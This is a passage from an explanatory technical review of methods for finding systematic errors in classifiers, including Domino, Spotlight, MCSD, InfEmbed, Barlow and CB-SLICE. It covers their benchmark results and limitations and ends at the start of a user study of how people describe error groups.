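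Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of missed cars might be "a photo of car". Domino also found a group of racing cars among the same car detector's errors. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out that a driverless-car company might not mind missing car interiors, but a Formula 1 broadcaster would mind missing racing cars.

### How much Domino finds

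In a real audit, nobody has a complete list of the classifier's weaknesses, so nobody can count the ones that Domino misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues got round this by planting weaknesses. They altered datasets in three ways and trained 1,235 classifiers on the results:

- In 706 settings, the label correlated with another attribute at a strength between 0.2 and 0.8, so the classifier could learn a shortcut.
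- In 202 settings, one subclass was rare, making up between 1% and 10% of its class.
- In 327 settings, between 1% and 30% of the labels in one subclass were wrong.

The benchmark included a classifier only if it was at least ten percentage points less accurate on the planted slice than elsewhere. Most settings used everyday images, but 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity.

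The main measure is precision-at-10. The researchers take the ten images that a method places most firmly in a group and count how many belong to the planted slice, using whichever group matches best. By their criterion, Domino, the best method of 2022, found 36% of the planted slices, while no earlier method found more than 23%. The true performance may be somewhat better, since a trained classifier also has weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding those. Precision-at-10 also does not measure whether a person would recognise what the images in a group have in common. A separate user study of Domino and PlaneSpot, a rival clustering method, examined that.

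In the third step, Domino is reported to have given the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. The detailed figures cover only everyday images. Domino's first choice out of thousands of phrases was the right name or a synonym for 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlation slices and 39% of the slices with wrong labels. The right name was among its first ten choices about half the time. The 36% rate for finding slices comes from a different measure and includes the medical data, so comparing it with these rates doesn't show that Domino names almost every slice it finds.

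The results for shortcuts are less encouraging. When every method used the same embeddings, Domino's mixture model had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.64 on the rare and mislabelled slices of everyday images, about double that of the next best method. On the correlation slices, it did worse than a baseline that sorts images only by their true and predicted labels. Labels alone can nearly isolate such a slice. If a necktie detector relies on eyeglasses, most of its false alarms will be people wearing glasses, so the set of all false alarms is already close to the slice. The baseline doesn't identify the glasses, though, so a person still has to notice them. More than half of the benchmark consists of correlation settings, so for many of the planted weaknesses, the useful part of an automatic audit may be the description and not the grouping.

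### Spotlight's search for one bad region

Spotlight, the method that found the Spanish reviews, came before Domino and influenced its design. It takes its embeddings from the last hidden layer of the model under audit. Instead of dividing all the data into groups, it searches for a single region where the loss is high. An input with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

which is 1 at the centre μ and falls to zero at a distance that depends on τ. Spotlight then chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss:

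maximise Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S

Without the minimum size S, the best region would be a tiny one around the worst input. d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the data for images and 5% for other inputs. The search starts with a region covering the whole dataset and gradually shrinks it. Spotlight finds another region by lowering the loss of the inputs it has already covered and searching again.

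The researchers tested Spotlight on a network that predicts perceived gender from photographs of faces. The first region Spotlight found contained faces in profile, the second mostly young children, the third faces in shadow or partly hidden, the fourth Black faces in poor light, and the fifth Asian faces. Spotlight had no labels for these properties.

They compared it with GEORGE, an older method for training more robust classifiers. GEORGE compresses the embeddings, typically to two dimensions, and clusters each class separately. On the faces it produced six clusters. Even in the three with the highest loss, the images had little in common except their label. On the Amazon reviews the two methods agreed more, and one of GEORGE's clusters also contained many of the Spanish reviews.

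Spotlight can find a weakness that spans several classes, which GEORGE can't do because it only splits existing ones. On ImageNet, Spotlight found groups such as dogs, tools, and animals hidden among green plants, where the network often recognized the general kind of object but chose the wrong class. GEORGE's clustering wouldn't have worked on ImageNet because each class has only 50 validation images.

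The same flexibility makes shortcuts harder to find. Spotlight uses only the loss, and a missed case and a false alarm can have the same loss, so one region can contain both. In the earlier example of the invented tag, pooling misses and false alarms hid the cue. The evidence for Spotlight also comes mostly from looking at pictures and judging whether they belong together. D'Eon and colleagues describe their results on chest X-rays and question answering as more ambiguous.

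### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, treat the problem as one of classification. For each class, they embed held-out images with CLIP and mark each one as right (cᵢ = +1) or wrong (cᵢ = −1) according to the original classifier's answer. They then train a linear support vector machine, or SVM, to predict that mark from the embedding:

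minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − cᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The first term favours a wide gap between correctly and incorrectly classified images, and the second penalises images that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. The resulting boundary is flat, and the failure direction is the vector w perpendicular to it. Images with the lowest w·x + b are those the SVM ranks as hardest. To describe the direction, the researchers score captions in the same way, after subtracting a general caption such as "a photo of a person".

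An SVM always produces a direction, even when the errors have nothing in common. The researchers therefore check how well the SVM predicts errors on images it wasn't trained on. On face images, this score rose as they strengthened a planted correlation, so the score gives some idea of whether a class has a consistent failure.

Their main test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on data with four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. The network was right on about 90% of old men and 92% of young women, but only 54% of old women and 57% of young men. Although the SVMs had no gender labels, old women and young men made up 89% of the images they flagged as likely errors, compared with 33% of the data.

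The comparison with 33% makes the method look better than it is, because the published accuracies imply that old women and young men already accounted for roughly 70% of the network's errors. Going from 70% to 89% is still a real gain. An SVM with a flat boundary can't fit every unusual mistake, so it tends to pick up the main pattern. Training the SVMs on equal numbers of all four groups also helped. When the researchers gave that data the same imbalance as the network's training set, the SVMs still picked out gender, and did so better than a ranking by the network's confidence.

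The gain was much smaller on chest X-rays, where a network detected effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among the images without effusion, 38% were taken from front to back, the position used for patients too ill to stand. These images made up 55% of the network's false alarms and 60% of the images that the SVM flagged. The network may well be using the position as a shortcut, but anyone with the position on record could have seen most of this pattern by counting errors.

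The SVM finds only one direction per class, so if a class has two unrelated failures, the direction will blend them or capture only the stronger one. Domino can separate them, but its descriptions on the face task were sometimes oddly specific. Its top phrases for one group included the names Carole Lombard and Tina Turner, while the SVM's captions described women with heavy makeup or brown hair.

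### Optimising error and similarity together

Both Domino and Spotlight aim for groups of similar images, but neither includes a direct measure of similarity within the group in what it maximises. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, added one. Their method, MCSD, links every image to its k nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, with qᵢⱼ = 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a group S is then

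MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_{i,j∈S} qᵢⱼ

which is the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that are also in the group. The researchers chose this over ordinary variance because variance sometimes gave the wrong order. For example, it was higher for blond men than for blond people in general, although the first group is more specific.

MCSD gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

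maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

where n is the number of images. The first sum rewards high loss, the second rewards images that are neighbours of each other, and λ sets the balance. The user chooses α, the largest share of the data that the group may contain. To find a second group, MCSD removes the first and runs again.

Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with three older methods on dcbench, a public benchmark of 886 settings that came out of the Domino work. The table gives precision-at-10 in per cent.

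| Method | Correlation | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

MCSD beats Domino, previously the best method on this benchmark, by about ten percentage points in every column. MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that means little because it is designed to maximise compactness. Correlation slices remain its weakest category, and the comparison leaves out the simple baseline that had beaten Domino on them.

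MCSD also found a plausible shortcut in CelebA data with no planted correlation. A network trained to recognise blond hair was right on 76% of blond people but only 34% of those in MCSD's group. The sampled images from that group were all of men, compared with just over half of those from Domino's group. The network's accuracy was even lower on Spotlight's group, at 26%, but that group was less compact. Yu and colleagues prefer the more compact group because people can interpret it more easily. That is reasonable for finding a cue, but someone who only wants to know where the model is least reliable might prefer Spotlight's group.

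Because MCSD needs only a loss for each input, it also works outside image classification. In a driving dataset, it revealed that a network was worse at detecting pedestrians at night. In a collection of online comments, a classifier recognised 61% of toxic comments overall but only 25% of those in the group MCSD identified. Most of these expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups, so the classifier may have treated such language as a sign that a comment was harmless.

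### Errors on individual objects

A photograph of a street may contain twenty cars, of which a detector misses one. An embedding of the whole photograph says little about why. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, approach such errors by writing down possible weaknesses first and then testing them. Their method has four steps:

1. A large language model lists conditions that might make the task hard, such as a bicycle lying on the ground.
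2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes regions of sample images from the dataset. The language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses.
3. A vision-language model judges how well each object fits each hypothesis. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in its answer.
4. A statistical test keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises.

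The test uses only objects with a score above 0.5. It slides a window along the ranked objects, fits a line to each window, and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. Because one steep window is enough, the test is weaker than requiring errors to rise steadily. But an alternative based on rank correlation gave almost the same results, with an F1 score of 0.78 compared with 0.77.

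To evaluate the method, the team built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 images. They pooled the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. Three researchers then defined 42 kinds of error, half for detection and half for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On detection, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best rival, HiBug2, which labels objects with tags and searches for combinations of tags that go with errors. GH-ESD also produced only 102 slices, compared with 3,666 for HiBug2. Relations such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" are hard to express with tags but easy to write as a sentence.

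These scores probably overstate how well GH-ESD would do in a real audit. The team replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, so the benchmark lacks the unexplained errors that a real audit would include. Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 on their own, while those drawn from the dataset scored only 0.21. Most of the performance therefore comes from predicting what is likely to be hard. This works for hidden bicycles, but a language model is less likely to predict that a dataset's horse pictures carry a copyright tag.

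Zhang and colleagues also tested GH-ESD on image classification, where the spurious cues were known. They compared it with methods including FACTS, which first amplifies a classifier's reliance on correlations and then looks for slices, and ViG-FACTS, a version that also uses the location of the relevant features. NICO++ has three levels of correlation between objects and their surroundings. All figures are precision-at-10.

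| Dataset | Failure directions | Domino | FACTS | ViG-FACTS | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NICO++, 75% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| NICO++, 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| NICO++, 95% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Four of the five methods have a perfect score on Waterbirds, so it is too easy a test to distinguish them. On NICO++, the newer methods are more than twice as precise as Domino and failure directions. Domino also beats failure directions in every row, although Jain and colleagues found the reverse on CelebA. Jain and colleagues were predicting age, while Zhang and colleagues were predicting blond hair, so the ranking seems to depend on the task. The comparison doesn't include MCSD, so it doesn't show whether MCSD or GH-ESD is better at finding shortcuts.

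### Adding reports and records

Medical images usually come with a written report and a record of how the image was taken. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) applies Domino's mixture model to embeddings of the image, the report and the record. The framework describes a group by finding words that are more common in the texts of misclassified cases than in those of correctly classified cases from the same class.

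The experiments used chest X-ray classifiers with three planted failures. In the first, medical devices such as tubes had a 0.7 correlation with the absence of a pneumothorax (the reverse of the usual chest-drain problem). In the second, only 2% of the training images of enlarged hearts were side views. In the third, 30% of the positive labels on frontal views were wrong. Each failure was tested in 100 runs, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images per run, and 20% of the test images came from the weak group. The table gives precision-at-10 for some of the combinations. The baseline, which uses no grouping, is the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute.

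| Embedding | Correlation | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image, report and record | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Image and record | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and record | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Record only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Using all the inputs together was no better than using the image alone for the device shortcut, and worse than the baseline for wrong labels. The record did best on rare views, but it includes each image's view, so the answer was already in the input. The gains over the baseline also look larger than they are, because Liu and colleagues report the best of up to five groups and choose it by checking against the planted attribute, which an auditor couldn't do.

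The descriptions were more consistent than the groups. For the device shortcut, words such as "tube" and "line" appeared with every embedding. For the wrong labels, the distinctive word was "portable". Portable X-rays are frontal ones, so a radiologist could have worked out the connection to frontal views. Without grouping, the only distinctive word was "normal".

The wrong labels were a problem because the weak group was small and Domino's mixture model favours large clusters. When the researchers raised the group's share of the test set from 20% to 30%, precision improved for every embedding. In a single preliminary run, they also clustered only the misclassified images within each class, which more than doubled precision for every embedding except the record alone.

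## Can errors be grouped by their cause?

Most of the methods described so far group errors by how similar the inputs look, but inputs that look alike can fail for different reasons. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hip-fracture detector moved to a new hospital. It might fail on some X-rays because it learned to rely on a signature left by the first hospital's scanner, and on others because the patients are different. Both faults produce misread hip X-rays, but they need different remedies. A slice can therefore be coherent because its members share a visible property or because their errors share a cause, though a shared cause is much harder to establish.

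Researchers have looked for the causes of errors by identifying features that correlate with failure, tracing each error to training examples, and using models that must predict named concepts before they predict a class.

### Features that go with failure

Barlow, the tool by Singla and colleagues, takes its features from a second, adversarially trained network. During that kind of training, an algorithm finds the small change to each image that most increases the loss, and the network then learns to get the changed image right:

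minimise over θ: the average of max ℓ(h_θ(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ

The researchers chose an adversarially trained network because people can recognise its features more easily. If you alter a picture to make one unit in an ordinary network respond more strongly, you mostly get noise. In an adversarially trained network, the same procedure often brings out a visible object, such as a buckle.

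Barlow works as follows:

1. Run every image through the adversarially trained network and record the values in its second-to-last layer.
2. Put together all images with the same true label, or all images with the same predicted label.
3. Keep the 20 features with the highest mutual information with failure. This measures how much knowing the feature's value reduces the uncertainty about whether the audited model got the image wrong.
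4. Train a decision tree, at most three splits deep, to separate failures from successes using those features.
5. Rank the tree's end groups, or leaves, by importance, which is error rate times error coverage.

For each feature, people see the images that activate it most, heatmaps of where it activates, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly.

In one example, Singla and colleagues audited a standard network on ImageNet pictures of purses and found that it misclassified 30.9% of them. They used Barlow to split the pictures on a feature that responds to buckles. The following table is based on their published figures.

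| Group | Share of purse images | Error rate | Error coverage | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature weak | 47% | 41.8% | 64% | 0.268 |
| Buckle feature strong | 53% | 21.0% | 36% | 0.076 |
| All purses | 100% | 30.9% | 100% | 0.309 |

The network fails twice as often when the buckle feature is weak, and that group contains nearly two thirds of the failures. Even there, it gets 58% of the pictures right, so a missing buckle can't fully explain the errors. As a failure predictor, this tree would predict success for both groups, so its precision and recall would be zero. Singla and colleagues therefore add up the importance of the leaves instead. The total here is 0.343, and the increase over the base error rate of 0.309 measures how much the split helps. Importance is useful only for ranking leaves within a tree, since the undivided set of purses scores higher than either part.

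Singla and colleagues distinguish two faults that can produce such a pattern. A spurious feature, such as food on a plate, has no causal connection to the class. An overemphasised feature does belong to the class, but the model gives it too much weight and fails when it is missing. They classify the buckle as overemphasised. The tree doesn't show which fault is present, so a person has to decide. In a study with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, all could describe the feature in at least one of the two cases they inspected, and ten could in both. One thought a feature linked to failures on seat belts was detecting hair.

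However, a feature can be correlated with failure even if the model doesn't use it. Of the pictures that the network labelled as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, 20.9% showed something else. That rose to 31.8% when a dog-collar feature was weak. Singla and colleagues treat the collar as a spurious cue and suggest adding pictures of ridgebacks without one. But the same pattern would appear in a network that ignored collars, as long as real ridgebacks wear them more often than the dogs it confuses with ridgebacks. A network that relied too much on collars would tend to show the opposite pattern, because it would mistake more collared dogs of other breeds for ridgebacks.

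The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, and that features taken from a network other than the audited one may describe the data rather than what the audited network represents. Their results suggest that this matters. They looked for leaves that had an error rate at least ten percentage points above the base rate and contained more than 20% of the errors. With one split and grouping by true label, Barlow found such a leaf for 60% of classes in the standard network and for 98% in an adversarially trained network like the one supplying the features. Part of that difference may arise because adversarially trained networks usually make more errors, which makes a ten-point increase easier to reach.

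Another weakness is that these examples come from ImageNet's training images, which the researchers used because each class has about 1,300 of them. The network may have memorised the images that contradict a shortcut.

### Errors with the same training examples behind them

Wang and colleagues define a shared cause in terms of the training data. In their method, InfEmbed, two errors belong together if the same training examples helped or harmed the model on both. The method relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example z would change if someone removed a training example z′ and retrained the model. Retraining for every training example would take far too long, so the estimate uses derivatives of the loss L at the trained model's parameters:

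I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on z fastest. H is the Hessian, a matrix that measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Leaving H aside, if the gradients for z and z′ point the same way, training on z′ also helped the model with z. Removing z′ would raise the loss on z, so the influence is positive. If the gradients point in opposite directions, training on z′ made the model worse on z, and the influence is negative.

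The influences of all training examples on z form a list as long as the training set, which is too long to cluster comfortably. Wang and colleagues shorten it by approximating H⁻¹ as Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where λ is a small diagonal matrix. Each example then gets an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers:

μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

The dot product of two embeddings, μ(z′) · μ(z), approximates the influence. The researchers prove that test examples with similar embeddings also have similar full lists of influences on them. InfEmbed can therefore cluster the short embeddings with K-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into K groups, each around a centre.

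A simplified case shows which errors end up together. If only the model's last layer counts, the dot product of two examples' gradients is

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

where x is the model's representation of the input, p is its list of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Suppose a two-class detector is wrong with 90% confidence. For two missed cases, the first factor is 1.62. For a missed case and a false alarm, it is −1.62. For a missed case and a case the detector gets right with 99% confidence, it is only 0.018. InfEmbed therefore tends to keep misses and false alarms apart, which Spotlight doesn't do and which Domino does only with a suitable value of γ.

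The same formula suggests that "wrong for the same reason" is too strong a claim. When only the last layer is used, two errors have similar gradients if the model represents the inputs similarly and makes the same mistake on them. Including more layers adds information, but the method still identifies a shared pattern of influence, not the property of the training images that caused the errors.

On dcbench, the benchmark of planted weaknesses, InfEmbed beat Domino in 1,219 of 1,235 settings. The table gives precision-at-10.

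| Data | Method | Rare subclass | Correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Everyday images | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-rays | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Brain recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Brain recordings | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The gain on X-rays with a planted correlation is only two percentage points. The larger gains on everyday images may depend on how well each team set up Domino. Domino did better in Eyuboglu and colleagues' own tests on rare and mislabelled slices, although those tests may have included simulated classifiers.

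Results are more mixed on SpotCheck, a benchmark that Plumb, Johnson and colleagues introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022). It uses synthetic images and a network that has to detect squares but has planted weaknesses, such as squares that appear together with circles. In Wang and colleagues' version, InfEmbed found 91% of the weaknesses, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, the next best method. But 15% of InfEmbed's groups matched none of the planted weaknesses, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

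To explain a group, InfEmbed finds its opponents, the training examples with the most harmful total influence on it. In one test, a model used X-rays of hands to sort patients into five stages of development. The researchers added an artificial mark (a tag, a stripe or a blur, in separate runs) to every training image from the mid-puberty class, but not to the test images. In each run, the worst group contained mid-puberty test images, and about 80% of its opponents were marked training images. Training examples normally help a model with other examples of the same class, so opponents from the same class are a useful warning, though someone would still have to look at the images and notice the mark.

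The ImageNet example is harder to interpret. InfEmbed put misclassified vine snakes and analogue clocks in one group. Four of the group's opponents showed a clock hand, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the network confuses the hands with snakes. Grouping by appearance might never have put those pictures together. But to save effort, the researchers searched for opponents among the test images, as if these were training data. The clock hands therefore suggest what the network confuses, but they don't show which training images caused the errors.

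InfEmbed also sorted the mistakes of a language model that classifies news articles as world, business, sport or science and technology. Nine groups contained 92% of its 475 errors. One group consisted of 45 business articles that the model had labelled as world news. They included reports about Britain, Nigeria and the Ivory Coast, so the model may treat a country's name as a sign of world news, though nobody tested this by removing the names. In another group, the model mostly labelled technology articles as business. These articles were about companies such as Google and Intel, so the reference labels were debatable. Four classes allow only twelve kinds of error, and a table of true and predicted labels would have shown much of this structure. But InfEmbed also split the business articles labelled as world news into at least two groups, which the table would not have done.

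### Predicting concepts before classes

CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, works on concept bottleneck models, which are networks with two parts. The first part predicts which concepts from a named list, such as "black bill" or "lake", are present. The second predicts the class from those concepts alone. This design links the model's explanation to its prediction, and a researcher can overwrite a concept to see how the predicted class changes.

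CB-SLICE uses this in three steps:

1. Find the concepts that matter to the errors. For each misclassified image and each concept i, compute how much the class prediction ŷ changes when someone sets the concept to absent or present.
2. Cluster the misclassified images by their predictions for those concepts.
3. Explain each cluster by finding which concepts, when changed, most affect an image's membership of it.

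The score in the first step is

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

where ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. CB-SLICE averages the score over the misclassified images in each class and keeps the top ten concepts per class.

A drawback of this score is that a concept the model gets confidently wrong can score low, even if correcting it would fix the error. Konforti and colleagues pass only yes-or-no concepts to the second part of the network, so setting a concept to the value already predicted changes nothing. Only the effect of flipping it counts, weighted by the probability the model gives to the other value. If the model gives "medium size" a probability of 0.6, the weight is 0.4, but at 0.99 the weight is only 0.01.

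To cluster errors, CB-SLICE first converts each concept probability p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. It then fits a mixture model like Domino's, but only to misclassified images. Two extra terms reward clusters whose members share the same true concept values and the same predicted values. For example, a cluster might contain small birds that the model classified as medium-sized.

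The third step gives only indirect evidence about causes because it measures how changing a concept moves an image from one cluster to another, not whether the change corrects the class prediction. The resulting keywords identify the concepts that define a cluster of errors. The first step limits them to concepts that can affect predictions, but to test whether they cause the errors, a researcher would still need to correct them and count how many errors disappear.

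Most usefully, the output separates two kinds of failure that clustering by appearance alone wouldn't distinguish, because the keywords also record whether the model predicted each concept correctly. In a test called MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits between 0 and 3. In one cluster, it got a concept wrong, misreading a 3 on the right as a 2 and giving the sum as 5 instead of 6. In another, it read both digits correctly as 1 but still got the sum wrong. The digits were red in 90% of the training images with two 1s, but not in this cluster, and the model had seen too few non-red pairs to learn that they also add up to 2. More varied pictures of the digit 3 might help with the first failure, and more non-red pairs of 1s with the second.

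Explanations are less tidy for real photographs. In Waterbirds, the dataset in which backgrounds correlate with types of bird, one cluster contained landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds. The background was part of the problem, but the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone can't explain the errors. The model also wrongly predicted "medium size" for the birds in this cluster, and about 94% of birds with that label are waterbirds. This explanation is more specific than a caption mentioning the beach or the ocean.

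Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known weaknesses. The table shows results on a bottleneck model whose two parts they trained one after the other. Each cell gives precision-at-10, followed by homogeneity, which is the share of the best-matching group that belongs to the known slice.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
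| CelebA | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

Spotlight and plain K-means did much worse, with a precision of at most 0.21. CB-SLICE had the best homogeneity on every dataset, but part of that advantage comes from leaving out the images the model gets right. Based on the published accuracies, sorting the misclassified images by true class would give a homogeneity of about 0.59 on Waterbirds and 0.61 on MetaShift. Using concepts raises these figures to 0.70 and 0.76, a real but smaller gain.

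The comparison also puts Domino at a disadvantage. The team chose Domino's number of groups with a general measure of cluster quality, which gave between two and six instead of the usual 25, while CB-SLICE used between seven and sixteen. With only four groups for 3,696 Waterbirds images, Domino could hardly isolate the 44 waterbirds on land.

### Whose representation to use

Konforti and colleagues object to explanations from an outside model. They give the example of a cluster of misclassified women in CelebA, for which a captioning tool gave the keyword "native" and Domino's method gave "man". Both words may come from the outside model's own associations. Wang and colleagues add the practical objection that CLIP doesn't cover other kinds of data, such as audio or graphs.

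Jain and colleagues found a good reason to use an outside model anyway. They repeated their search for failure directions in the age classifier with three sets of features. CLIP worked best, and features from a network trained on ImageNet were only slightly worse. When they used the classifier's own second-to-last layer, the results closely followed the classifier's confidence, so the search added little to a list of its least certain answers. This is because the classifier computes its class scores as a linear function of that layer, and the SVM that looks for failures is also linear, so it can easily reproduce the classifier's confidence.

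The second problem was that the classifier had memorised its training images. Because it classified them all correctly, an SVM using the classifier's features marked every one as correct, including the old women and young men that the classifier often got wrong in new images. The researchers wanted to find such training images and give them more weight, but couldn't do so with these features. The ImageNet network's good result suggests that the benefit came mainly from using features that hadn't been fitted to these labels, rather than from CLIP's knowledge of language.

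Eyuboglu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping Domino's clustering and changing only the embedding. On everyday images, CLIP and another large pretrained image model, BiT, did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 percentage points in precision-at-10. The gap between CLIP and the classifier's own features was much smaller for slices caused by a correlation. On chest X-rays, the classifier's own features were worst for rare and mislabelled slices but competitive for correlations. The researchers argue that a model has to represent any cue it relies on. If a rare subclass makes no difference to the model's answers, the model may not represent that subclass separately.

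Some evidence favours the model's own features more strongly. Plumb and colleagues developed both PlaneSpot and SpotCheck. PlaneSpot compresses the audited model's representation to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence and clusters the result. On the group's synthetic images, it found 88% of the planted weaknesses. Spotlight, which also uses the model's own features, found 79%, Domino 64% and Barlow 43%. PlaneSpot and Spotlight were also less sensitive than the other two to which properties defined a weakness.

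On photographs, PlaneSpot found 48% of the weaknesses, Domino 38%, Spotlight 14% and Barlow 9%. Domino's lead over Spotlight there came partly from CLIP, which Plumb and colleagues think is better suited to photographs than to synthetic shapes. They created the weaknesses by mislabelling certain combinations of objects in the training data. A network that has learned those labels must represent the mislabelled combinations differently, which helps any method that uses its features, but it might not represent a naturally rare subclass differently.

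These results measure how well a method finds groups of errors, while Konforti and colleagues' objection is about explaining them, so the two are compatible. CLIP can find a group of old women that the age classifier gets wrong without showing that the classifier used gender. The audited model's own features have a similar limitation, because a model must represent any cue it relies on but can also represent many things that don't affect its answers. An outside representation has the better record for finding unknown weaknesses, especially rare subclasses. The model's own representation does about as well for shortcuts and is closer to the decision that needs explaining. With either representation, someone still has to change the suspected cause and see whether the errors go away.

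A concept bottleneck makes such changes easy, but it requires much longer training and detailed labels. On the three photographic datasets, Konforti and colleagues trained the bottleneck models for 400 or 450 passes through the data, compared with 25 for an ordinary network. The models also needed a label for every concept in every image, including 112 concepts for parts of birds on Waterbirds and 39 facial attributes on CelebA. If nobody has listed a concept such as "copyright tag", CB-SLICE can't name it. On MetaShift, the concept labels came from CLIP, so even this method can depend on an outside model.

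CB-SLICE applies only to concept bottleneck models. Someone who wants to audit an ordinary network has to train a bottleneck model in its place. The two may fail differently, so an explanation of the bottleneck model's errors may not apply to the ordinary network. On MetaShift, the ordinary network was right on 68% of outdoor cats and 76% of indoor dogs, while the bottleneck model in the table was right on 56% and 48%. On MNIST-Sum, the ordinary network got 36% of the plain pairs of 1s right and the bottleneck models got none. Konforti and colleagues point out that developers can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network, which would reduce this problem, but they didn't test CB-SLICE that way.

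*LADDER* (2024) describes a compromise that works with ordinary classifiers. It maps the classifier's representation of an image into a space shared with text, and a language model then proposes attributes whose absence might be associated with errors. For each attribute, the method collects the images in a class that match it poorly and checks whether their error rate is well above that of the whole class. The groups therefore depend on what the classifier represents, although the language model supplies the words. Like Barlow's trees, the check shows that errors are more common without the attribute, but not that its absence causes them.

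Researchers have begun making similar comparisons for language models. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's raw internal values with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts those values into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. A program chose online comments and requested labels for whether each belonged to a given group. For comments that had drawn a "disagree" reaction, the best classifier using raw values reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels, and the best using autoencoder features reached 83.0% with 1,000. With a simple linear classifier, the autoencoder features did slightly better than the raw values, at 83.0% to 81.0%. People had defined the groups in advance, so the experiment measures how easily a program can learn to recognise a group, not whether the model gets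 the comments in it wrong for the same reason.

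## Are the discovered groups real weaknesses?

Most of the scores in the last two sections measure whether a method can recover a weakness that researchers planted or already knew about. In a real audit, a person has to describe what a group of failures has in common and act on that description, perhaps by collecting more training images of that kind. The effort is wasted if the description is wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people's descriptions are right.

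### Testing people's descriptions

The researchers trained a network to recognise everyday objects in COCO, a large collection of photographs, without planting any weaknesses. They chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four groups, and the researchers made four more by drawing at random from the network's errors. Every image contained the object, so every error was a failure to recognise it.

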